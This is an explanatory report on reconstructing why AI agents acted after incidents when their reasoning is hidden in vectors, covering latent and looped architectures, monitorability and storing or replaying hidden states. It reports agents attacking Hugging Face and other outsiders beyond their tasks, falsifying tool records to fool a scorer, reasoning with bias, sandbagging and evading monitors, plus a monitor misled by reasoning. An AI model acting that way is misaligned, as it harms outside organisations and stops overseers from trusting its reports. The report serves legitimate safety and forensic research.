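# Post-incident forensic reconstruction of AI decisions without readable reasoning traces

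## Readable reasoning, latent reasoning and what remains after an incident

Post-incident forensic reconstruction of an AI decision means establishing what an AI agent did, and why, after it has caused harm. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so the text it produces can send an email, run a program or move money. Its operator usually keeps an action log of the inputs the agent received, the tool calls it made, the results that came back and the messages it sent. The log is good evidence of what happened. To work out why, investigators rely heavily on the chain of thought, which is the reasoning that many current models write out in words before they act. The readable trace is the stored chain of thought from one episode.

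Neural networks don't have to reason in words. Some research models do all their intermediate steps in vectors of numbers, which is known as latent reasoning, and since September 2026 researchers have publicly debated whether a leading commercial model has moved partway toward it. After an incident with a model that reasons only in vectors, an investigator could have every input, every action and perhaps the vectors themselves, and still have no account in any human language of why the agent acted.

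### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer alters the vector arithmetically, using weights fixed in training. The vector at a given layer and token position is called a hidden state, or activation. An output layer then converts the final hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the stack again on the longer text. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay for general readers, says current frontier models probably have around 100 layers, with hidden states thousands of numbers long.

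In an ordinary model, information moves only forward along the text and up through the layers. It moves forward through attention, which lets a layer working on the current token use hidden states from earlier tokens. A result that first appears at layer 80 cannot return to layer 5 for more work unless the model writes it out as a token and reads it back in at the bottom. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this route carries at most about 17 bits per token.

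### How a written chain of thought carries results forward

A model asked to multiply 17 by 24, subtract 8 and divide by 5 may not have enough layers to do all of it in one pass. It can use the text it writes as working memory. If it first writes "17 × 24 = 408", later passes can read 408 and write 400, then 80. A model with L layers can perform at most L layer-steps in a row before it must write a token, but over n tokens it can perform up to n × L.

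*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, bases a safety argument on the design of transformers, which nearly all frontier models use. In a transformer, any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps must at some point pass through the chain of thought. People can usually read this text, because the model learned to write from human text and by default uses words much as people do. The paper distinguishes two reasons why a model might think out loud: necessity, when the task is too hard to finish without writing, and propensity, when the model could manage without writing but tends to write anyway.

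The distinction matters to an investigator. When a task requires written steps, the trace must contain something the model used. On an easier task, the model writes a trace out of habit, which training can change. Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that even on tasks that need written steps, the chain of thought can contain only harmless-looking ones while the incriminating part stays in the hidden states. They also left open whether the most serious harms need difficult reasoning. They listed new architectures among several threats to readable reasoning, since a model that reasons in vectors might never need to put a thought into words.

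The loss of readable reasoning is usually measured by its effect on monitorability, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Because the definition includes actions, a model can lose much of its readable reasoning and remain partly monitorable.

### Continuous thoughts: feeding the hidden state back in

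The most direct way to take reasoning out of words is to skip the output layer. The model computes its final hidden state and, where it would normally choose a token, feeds the vector itself back in as the next input. Such a vector is a continuous thought. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, set out the recurrence, which in slightly simplified notation is:

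hₖ = F(x, z₁, …, zₖ₋₁),  zₖ = g(hₖ)

Here x is the prompt, and F is one full pass through the layers, with the result taken from the last position. The function g either leaves that vector unchanged or applies a small learned transformation, and zₖ is the k-th continuous thought. For k = 1 there are no earlier thoughts, so h₁ depends only on the prompt. After a fixed number K of thoughts, the model returns to choosing tokens and writes its answer using the prompt and all K vectors. It therefore makes K + 1 passes before it produces its first answer token. A 12-layer model with six continuous thoughts can run 84 consecutive layer-steps without readable output, while the same model without them produces a token after 12.

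Aswal and colleagues examine two designs, Coconut and CODI, which share this loop but differ in how developers train them. Training for Coconut starts with written reasoning and gradually replaces it with continuous thoughts, one segment at a time. CODI uses self-distillation, in which a model acts as its own teacher and learns to compress its written reasoning into a few vectors.

Latent reasoning works on a small scale. Aswal and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on school arithmetic problems. The version that wrote its reasoning in words got 41.9% right, while CODI and Coconut, which reasoned in vectors called continuous thoughts, got 41.8% and 35.7%. When the researchers removed the continuous thoughts at test time, CODI fell to 25.6% and Coconut to 7.7%, so the vectors contributed to the arithmetic answers. Removing them made almost no difference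 on a puzzle about following links through a graph (Coconut went from 98.0% to 97.8%, and CODI stayed at 80.0%). An investigator who finds a stored continuous thought therefore cannot assume that it contributed to the outcome. The study's percentages are also a poor guide to how a commercial agent would behave, because its models are tiny by current standards, the largest having about a billion parameters.

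### Recurrent depth: running the same layers again

A recurrent-depth model, or looped transformer, still produces a token after every pass, but it makes each pass longer by repeating some of its layers. Astral Codex Ten gives an example with four layers in which layers 2 and 3 run three times. The data go through the layers in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, so the model does eight layers of processing with only four layers of weights. A model with a layers before the loop, b layers inside it, c layers after it and r repetitions has a depth of a + r × b + c for each token.

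Repeating layers is attractive because it can reduce the computing power that each prompt requires, as Fortune (2026) reported, at a time when businesses complain about the price of the most advanced models. The gain is limited because a repeated layer reuses the same stored knowledge, while a new layer adds room for more. Astral Codex Ten also explains that developers do not loop until the problem is solved because models learn to reason in words from the enormous stock of human writing, and nobody yet knows how to train them to do all their reasoning in an endless internal loop.

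Raschka, who writes technical explanations of language models, points out that looping adds computation in hidden states before the next token, just as ordinary layers do. This does not by itself remove the chain of thought. A model that loops more may need fewer written steps, but so may a bigger model.

This comparison depends on which hidden states each repetition can read. If the early repetitions at a new token can read hidden states from the late repetitions at the previous token, a chain of computation can run from token to token through hidden states alone. The chain then grows with the length of the text, whatever the text says, and a low depth per token no longer limits how much reasoning goes unwritten.

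### The dispute over Astra

On 1 September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra, a model it was about to release. The report's source was an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). "Neuralese" is the nickname for reasoning in vectors that people cannot read. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded that if the report was accurate, the change might be the "single worst development" so far for AI safety and security.

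Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4, from 2023, could not do much in a single pass, so if Astra's passes are at most twice as deep, it should still have to write down much of its reasoning. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny the use of recurrence. In the same post, quoted at length in Reece's *Astra* (2026), Pachocki called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and said it was getting worse for reasons that do not depend on architecture.

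If the reported factor of two is right, it is a good answer to the claim that Astra thinks mostly in vectors. It is less effective against a follow-up objection from Greenblatt, which *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes, that the number of loops may be low today but could be easy to increase under competitive pressure. Hashim also doesn't say whether the figure refers to depth per token or over a whole run of text, and the wiring problem depends on which it is.

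*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model on tasks it had to answer without any chain of thought. It roughly estimates that Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers' earlier median forecast was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028. If Pachocki's figure is right, a model of modest depth can now do tasks this long without writing out its reasoning.

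OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, describes reasoning models that can produce a long chain of thought before responding, and its section on data and training does not mention recurrence. So Astra writes its reasoning, and OpenAI monitors what it writes. But according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, better able to control its chain of thought, and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no evidence of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking text. The system card, as quoted by The Stack, calls the fall in monitorability "substantial".

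OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi quotes the card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Thezvi adds that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions could still catch particular sabotage or escape attempts.

It is hard to tell from outside how much of the decline comes from architecture. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), published by a large OpenAI team a week before the GPT-6.2 card, reported several causes. Models that predict text better, and models with some architectural changes, reason better without writing. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what it writes. The team treats both abilities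 as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. On 5 December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as only "reportedly" a looped transformer. The evidence for the loss of monitorability comes from OpenAI's own measurements, but the evidence for the loop as a cause is one anonymous source and a reply that did not deny it.

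### What survives in each case

Models differ in how much of their reasoning they write down. Even an ordinary reasoning model leaves some of it unwritten, Astra leaves more, and a pure continuous-thought model writes nothing between the prompt and the answer. The evidence available after an incident depends on how much the model wrote.

| Design | Readable trace | Hidden states, if available | Action log |
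|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model that writes its reasoning | Chain of thought | The work inside each pass | Survives |
| Recurrent-depth model that still writes | Chain of thought, possibly with fewer steps | The same, with a separate state for every repetition of a layer | Survives |
| Continuous-thought model | None between prompt and answer | All the intermediate reasoning, including the continuous thoughts | Survives |

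Hidden states are lost when the computation ends unless the operator stored them or can recompute them by running the same model again on the recorded inputs. In either case, investigators still have to work out what the numbers mean. The action log consists of ordinary text and database records, so investigators can read it without rerunning the model or interpreting its hidden states. A sensible operator keeps this log whatever the model's design.

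With a recurrent-depth model, the investigator has a word at every position and can examine what the model was computing around when it wrote that word. A continuous thought has no word attached, so the investigator knows only its place in the sequence and what came before and after, and has to work out everything else from the vector.

### The invoice case

An invented example shows what the action log leaves open. A manufacturing company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. An email, apparently from a packaging firm the company has used for years, contains an invoice for €48,200 and a request for payment into a new bank account. Company rules require a phone call to the supplier, on the number already on file, before any payment into a changed account. The agent cannot make phone calls, but it can ask an employee to do so.

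The agent's inputs contain three other items. The first is a forged note, forwarded below the invoice and apparently from the finance department, with the message that someone rang the supplier that morning and confirmed the new account. The second is a rule that exempts suppliers of more than five years' standing from a different check, which compares an invoice with the purchase order. The third is the agent's instruction for the day, which is to clear all due invoices by five o'clock.

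The log shows the agent opening the email, the supplier's record and the payment rules. The agent then pays without asking for a call, commenting "Known supplier, amount as expected". Three weeks later, the real packaging firm asks why it hasn't been paid.

The agent may have been deceived by the forged note. It may have misread the rules and stretched the exemption to cover the telephone call. Or it may have knowingly skipped the check to meet the deadline. These everyday words can be turned into claims about what the model computed, without any assumption that it has beliefs in the human sense:

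| Explanation | Did the model represent a call as required? | Did it represent the call as already made? |
|---|---|---|
| Deceived | Yes | Yes, wrongly |
| Misread the rule | No | No |
| Knowingly skipped the check | Yes | No |

The action log, including the comment on the payment, is identical under all three. The inputs do not distinguish them either, because the agent had the forged note, the exemption and the deadline regardless of which one led it to pay. A model might also represent the call as both unnecessary and already made, and an investigator would then have to find out which of the two led to the payment.

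A single line of a readable trace could distinguish between the explanations. "Finance has already rung them" points to deception, "long-standing supplier, so no call needed" to a misreading, and "no time for the call before five" to a knowing omission. Korbak and colleagues cite similar statements from misbehaving models, including "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Such a line may not be faithful, meaning that it may not match what produced the payment.

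Even a model that writes its reasoning might leave no such line here, because the decision is easy. A clerk would settle it in a few minutes, and Astra can probably succeed half the time, without writing anything, at tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. The comparison is loose because the time-horizon tests did not involve bookkeeping, but it suggests that a model of Astra's class could decide on this payment without writing about the telephone call. If the trace does mention the call, that will be because of the model's propensity to think out loud, which Korbak and colleagues describe as not generally robust.

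## What investigators learn from readable reasoning

Two investigations in 2026 show how useful a readable trace can be after a real incident. In both, AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, and investigators could read the agents' chains of thought alongside their actions. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research organisations, examined agents run by OpenAI, and Anthropic examined its own. Investigators could use the reasoning to answer questions that the actions left open, but it also misled some of the people and AI models that read it.

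### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, which proves that it broke in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents without its usual cyber safeguards and intended to keep them isolated from the internet and from each other.

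Many of the tasks were impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents given impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some found they could leave messages for one another in an internal store of software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on this improvised message board.

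Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents later attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model powered about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

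Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 transcripts, all of which included the full chain of thought. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and checked selected passages themselves.

### Why the agents attacked

During a test, the agents broke into a company that hosts datasets and downloaded private benchmark files. From these actions alone, the attack looks like a theft of exam answers, but the agents' reasoning shows that within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They didn't use this method because they had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained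 the flag the wrong way. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received a perfect score.

The agents already had the answers but lacked a way to get them past the scorer they imagined. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly a search for clues about how the scorer worked. To measure this, they had AI readers tag the reasons that 100 agents wrote down for joining the attack during the busiest hour on 11 July. An agent could have more than one reason.

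| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two figures are too close to separate the motives. The conclusion depends more on a second count, in which an AI reader picked one main motive for each agent. It chose understanding or reaching the scorer for around 60% of agents and finding solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications closely, and they warn that the two motives often overlapped. An agent might want another agent's record to copy a solution or to see how the scorer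 had treated it.

OpenAI's report, published on the same day, describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The METR and Redwood account is better supported, because it is based on a count and because an agent that could already calculate its flag had limited use for a solution. Still, two teams with access to the agents' reasoning attributed different motives to the same attack.

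### What the agents knew and what they considered

The reasoning gives much clearer evidence of whether the agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues checked between 10 and 30 transcripts and found no agent that had decided the attack was an intended part of its task. That is a small sample of the 700 attackers, but it is evidence against the most innocent explanation, that the agents had misunderstood the rules.

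A readable trace can also contain options that an agent considered and rejected, which leave little or nothing in an action log. One agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided against rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. An investigator with only the log couldn't tell this restraint from a lack of opportunity.

Investigators could tell from the log that no agent alerted a human, but not whether any had considered doing so and decided against it. They had GPT-5.6 Sol search all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that had considered reporting what was going on. One reasoned that it was not its task to report exposed credentials, and others saw no way to reach anyone. Nearly all the other agents never mentioned the option in their transcripts. This suggests a different remedy than if hundreds of agents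 had considered raising the alarm and decided against it.

The reasoning also changed how some suspicious acts could be interpreted. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying their own transcripts, which looks like an attempt to hide from investigators. In every case Wijk and colleagues saw, the purpose given in the reasoning was to fool the automated scorer. They found that reasoning about escaping human detection was rare and weak, but they could not rule out that their search had missed stronger examples.

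The agents do not seem to have falsified their chains of thought. A search for plans to do so found none, even though a scorer with the whole transcript could have read the reasoning. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why. One possible explanation they suggest is that the models learned in training not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. If so, the investigators had part of their evidence because of a training decision OpenAI made long before the incident.

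### Errors in the records and in the reading

In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, agents had falsified tool records, so the transcripts showed commands or results that differed from what had really happened. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot, but a more skilful falsification would be harder to find. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, unless OpenAI meant earlier training runs or a different set of logs.

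An action log is therefore not always stronger evidence than a chain of thought. In one of the falsified transcripts, the agent wrote excitedly in its reasoning that the trick had worked. An investigator with only the tool records would have had to detect the falsification by noticing that the result didn't match the command.

In *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, Kahn (2026) asked why OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the agents' activity logs. Wijk and colleagues attribute the gaps to transcripts that end early and to resets of the agents' containers (the closed-off environments in which they ran), which wiped recent activity.

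The AI readers made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, the AI-written summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. Greenblatt, quoted by Kahn, described the AI analysis as "often missing key details". He also pointed out that these agents had at least reasoned in natural language, which future agents may not do.

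Human readers also had trouble with the agents' clipped private shorthand, and the published report marks passages that the investigators could not understand. At first the investigators thought "PHASEONE" meant a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned only on their third visit, with a nearly complete set of transcripts, that it was the name of the agent that had started the board and of a successor that organised much of the work.

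### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, disclosed three cases in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during tests. The company found a fourth in August. In all four, an outside partner had built an exercise about a fictional company, and the model had to find a secret on a target machine. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

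| Model | What it did | How its reasoning mostly described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security vendor's database | Part of a simulated internet |
| Internal research model | Lost its own target when the machine shut down, then broke into a neighbouring system. It stopped after recognising a real company's name | Another contestant's target, inside a replica of the internet |
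| Claude Opus 4.7 | Found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, downloaded its users' data and deleted records | A real website that was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke its own target by accident and tried to abandon the task, but the command failed. It then entered an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information | Machines set up for the exercise |

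In all four cases, an agent working on an exercise attacked an outsider, but the written reasons differ in ways that matter for prevention. Opus 4.7 had already written that the website was real, so proof of that would have given it no new information. As far as the reasoning shows, its mistake was about permission. It assumed that any site with the right name that was reachable from the exercise network must be part of the exercise.

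### The belief that Anthropic stopped taking at face value

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, and the evidence was that they had repeatedly written so. Anthropic withdrew this inference in a later assessment, updated on 10 September, writing that it should have avoided such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

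The company now attributes the incidents to two kinds of misaligned behaviour. One is recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when doing so could cause harm. The other is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. Anthropic tested for bias in Mythos 5 by comparing two readings of the same evidence.

For the first reading, researchers showed each tool output that Mythos 5 had received during the incident to a separate instance of the same model, without the preceding context. They asked whether the output was evidence of a real system or a simulated one, and the separate instances judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. For the second reading, the researchers read the original chain of thought to see how Mythos 5 had treated the evidence as it arrived. It had clearly labelled the evidence as real in three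 cases (1% of actions), described the output as part of the simulation in 72%, and not addressed the question in 27%.

In one of the three cases, Mythos 5 ran into PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". One action later it reasoned that uploading a malicious package to the real PyPI would be wrong, then concluded with fair confidence that the internet was simulated. Much later, when security companies' scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

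The comparison is imperfect because the separate instances were answering a direct question and the original model was not. But this difference cannot explain the whole gap. Even if Mythos 5 had silently judged the evidence to be real in all of the 27% of cases where it wrote nothing on the subject, the total would be 28%, far below 79%.

A better objection is that Mythos 5 had evidence the separate instances lacked. According to its prompt, it had no internet access, so a model that trusted the prompt had some reason to doubt that a realistic website was real. But Mythos 5 then looked for phone numbers and cryptocurrency, which are unlikely parts of a simulated exercise, and it never systematically tested whether its network was real. Anthropic calls the model's assessment of the situation negligent as well as biased.

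The internal research model did run tests, and its bias looks milder. While deciding whether its internet was real, it interpreted 31% of the evidence as pointing to a real internet, 38% as pointing to a simulated one and 24% as ambiguous, and took no position on the rest. A separate instance judged that 66% of the same evidence pointed to a real internet. The two models' figures are not directly comparable, because the research model's figures cover only the period when it was actively considering the question.

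An investigator could produce the 79% figure for a model that reasons entirely in vectors, since it requires only the stored tool outputs and another copy of the model. The 1% figure requires the readable trace. Anthropic could measure the bias only because the trace recorded how Mythos 5 had interpreted what it saw. Without the trace, the investigator would know that the evidence looked real and that the model carried on anyway, but not whether the model never considered the question, recognised the danger and ignored it, or explained the evidence away.

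It is less certain whether what Mythos 5 wrote matched what it computed. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. But the model's answers to later questions contradicted each other, and attempts to translate its hidden states into words gave weak signs of doubts it had not written down.

### A monitor misled by the reasoning

Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. One of its monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, is a Claude Opus 4.8 model instructed to look for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour, followed by a second filter. Given the full Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the repeated statements about a simulation led it to classify the activity as permitted. It flagged about 50% when the researchers removed the chain of thought and left the user's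 messages, the tool calls and the results.

Monitors should still not ignore reasoning, because it helped in the case of the internal research model. The monitor caught that incident when it could read the reasoning, in which the model eventually noticed and described the harm, and missed it when it had only the actions and results. Anthropic suggests that the harm was hard to recognise from those alone. An investigator can run the same reader with and without the chain of thought and look closely at any case where the conclusions differ.

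The monitor accepted an agent's account of its situation too readily, much as GPT-5.6 Sol had in the Hugging Face inquiry and Anthropic's staff had in July. A readable explanation gives an investigator something to check, but a reader can also find it so convincing that checking seems unnecessary.

### Measurements of faithfulness

Researchers had reasons to distrust written reasoning before these incidents. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning in 25% of these cases and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In a second experiment, models learned to choose wrong answers that earned a reward. They chose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most settings their written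 reasoning disclosed this in fewer than 2% of cases.

Those questions were short, and a model can follow a hint without writing about it. The agents of 2026 worked for hours or days and wrote at length about what they were doing. OpenAI describes the models behind the Hugging Face attack as highly explicit about their attempts to deceive graders. The difficulty of the work may partly explain this. Korbak and colleagues argued that long chains of reasoning have to pass through text. If so, an agent running a complicated attack will find it hard to keep its plans out of the trace.

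The Mythos 5 episode shows that a long, explicit trace can still be unreliable on the point that matters most. The 2025 experiments counted cases where a model used a hint without mentioning it. Mythos 5, however, mentioned the decisive question repeatedly, so it would have passed a test that only checked whether the topic appeared in the trace. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the episode with stronger evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged this possibility more often but behaved much as before. Anthropic also cites its own evaluations of Mythos 5 and a 2026 paper by Betley and colleagues as evidence that models do not always write down everything they are thinking.

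Even so, Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience in interpreting them. That experience doesn't establish that the methods are accurate, but an investigator who loses the readable trace loses one of the two kinds of evidence that researchers know best how to use.

### What investigators can establish without the reasoning

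Both companies started finding their incidents without needing an agent's reasoning. On 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual calls between its internal systems. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them after its own security breach. Reading the agents' reasoning might have made detection faster. OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

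Anthropic's largest search also began with evidence of actions. The company had relied on AI agents for an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts, which missed the set containing the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. The first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, leaving 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. In the second stage, Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The first stage would work equally well for a model that reasons in vectors, because the model's tool calls would still contain addresses.

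Investigators can also work out which agent did what, and when. Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and had an AI agent trace where they came from. It traced 93 to the tool call that posted them and another six to a particular agent. The transcripts didn't record times for individual actions, so the team estimated them from places where the time happened to appear, such as the output of a command. In a test against known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, although a few estimates were wrong by hours.

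Some evidence of motive would also have survived, because the Hugging Face agents sent each other messages that mention the strict scorer they expected. These messages are outputs, so they belong in the action log. This helps only where agents cooperate in a language that people can read. The invoice agent worked alone, so its log would lead investigators to the payment, the account and the time, but would contain no messages to other agents that might have mentioned the missing telephone call.

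## Storing hidden states or recomputing them later

The invoice agent's hidden states existed only in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), where later requests soon overwrote them. Unless the operator copied them at the time, an investigator has to rebuild them by rerunning the model on the recorded inputs (replay). *TensorCommitments* (2026), a proposal for checking computation done by someone else, says current deployments provide "almost no traceability" of hidden states, so replay will often be the only option.

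### The cost of keeping every state

Take a model with 80 layers and hidden states 8,192 numbers wide, at 2 bytes per number. Each token position produces one hidden state per layer:

80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 1,310,720 bytes ≈ 1.3 MB

The hidden states for a million token positions take up about 1.3 TB. The text of a million tokens, at roughly four characters each, takes up about 4 MB, so the hidden states need over 300,000 times as much space. For a model of this size, the hidden states for 1,300 transcripts like those from the Hugging Face attack would take up about 1.7 PB, even if each transcript were only one million tokens long.

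An operator could save only the last layer, at 16 KB per position, but this would leave out all the layers below. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) calculates that it would still take 6.7 TB for 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens on Llama 3.1-70B. The operator could instead save every layer, but only around risky actions. Saving the 2,000 positions before a payment would take 2.6 GB. This works if the operator knows in advance which actions might cause harm.

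### A smaller record for continuous thoughts

The vector that a continuous-thought model feeds back into itself takes about 16 KB (8,192 × 2 bytes), one eightieth of the full record for the position.

An investigator who has the weights, the prompt and these vectors can recompute all the other hidden states. In Aswal and colleagues' recurrence, each pass depends only on the prompt x and the earlier thoughts z₁, z₂, …. To see how the model arrived at its third thought, the investigator feeds in x, z₁ and z₂ and reads the states at all 80 layers. To examine the answer, the investigator feeds in the prompt, every thought and the answer tokens written so far.

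Recorded vectors let every pass start from the input the model used, provided the operator saves them without further rounding. In exact arithmetic the operator would not need to store them, because the prompt determines z₁, the prompt and z₁ determine z₂, and so on. In practice a recomputed z₁ differs slightly from the original, so the next pass starts from the wrong vector.

The investigator can also recompute z₃ from the recorded z₁ and z₂ and compare it with the recorded z₃. If the two differ by more than rounding error, the weights are wrong, the prompt is incomplete or someone has altered the record.

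### Recurrent depth and the random start

A recurrent-depth model still writes tokens, which can be recorded instead of vectors at a few bytes each. Saving all its hidden states would take a lot of storage even for a small model. Huginn, the proof-of-concept model from *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025), has only 3.5 billion parameters and eight layers, but it typically repeats the middle four layers 32 times, for an effective depth of 132. Each state is 5,280 numbers wide, so saving them all would take 1.4 MB per position, slightly more than for the 80-layer model.

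Huginn also needs something besides tokens and weights, because its loop starts from random numbers:

e = P(x),  s₀ ~ N(0, σ²I),  sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁),  p = C(sᵣ)

P is the opening layers, which turn the tokens x into a representation e. R is the repeated block, and C is the closing layers, which produce the probabilities p for the next token after r repetitions. The starting state s₀ is freshly drawn at random, so an investigator needs either s₀ itself, at about 10.6 KB per position, or the seed that generated it. A seed takes a few bytes, but it works only if the replay software generates the same random numbers in the same order.

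A replay may still be useful if the seed is lost. Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn's states follow similar paths from different starting points. Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Depth Truncation*, measured a related property by adding noise worth 10% of a state's size and tracking it through later repetitions. In Huginn, the noise shrank to 0.892 of its previous size at each repetition, which would leave under 3% of it after 32. A replay from a different starting point should therefore finish close to the original, although its early repetitions will differ. This may not hold for other recurrent models. In every other model Dau and colleagues tested, including a smaller recurrent one, the noise grew by 1 to 7% per step, and they could not establish why Huginn was different.

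The operator must also record Huginn's optional settings. One stops the loop early on a token when two successive repetitions give nearly the same prediction. A tiny numerical difference could make a replay stop one repetition sooner, so the record should include the number of repetitions for each token. Another setting saves memory by overwriting the attention data from earlier repetitions. A third starts each token's loop from the previous token's final state instead of random numbers. Hidden states then pass directly from token to token, and the operator should save them as it would continuous thoughts.

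### Why a replay differs from the original run

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a sum can change the answer. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1 in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. BF16 can represent 1 and about 1.0078, but nothing between them. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. If the computer adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds back to 1 again.

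GPUs split long sums into parts, and the split depends on how much other work the GPU has. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows a GPU computing (a + b) + (c + d) when it handles one request and ((a + b) + c) + d when it handles four. Commercial servers process many customers' requests in batches, so the invoice agent's hidden states depended very slightly on which other requests arrived at the same moment. An investigator is unlikely to have a record of those requests.

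*God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) distinguishes this batch effect from the effects of changing hardware or software. It also describes a third kind of variation, which occurs between runs with identical inputs and conditions, but says the operations that cause it are uncommon in modern language models. An investigator who could recreate the original batch and environment would therefore remove most of the variation.

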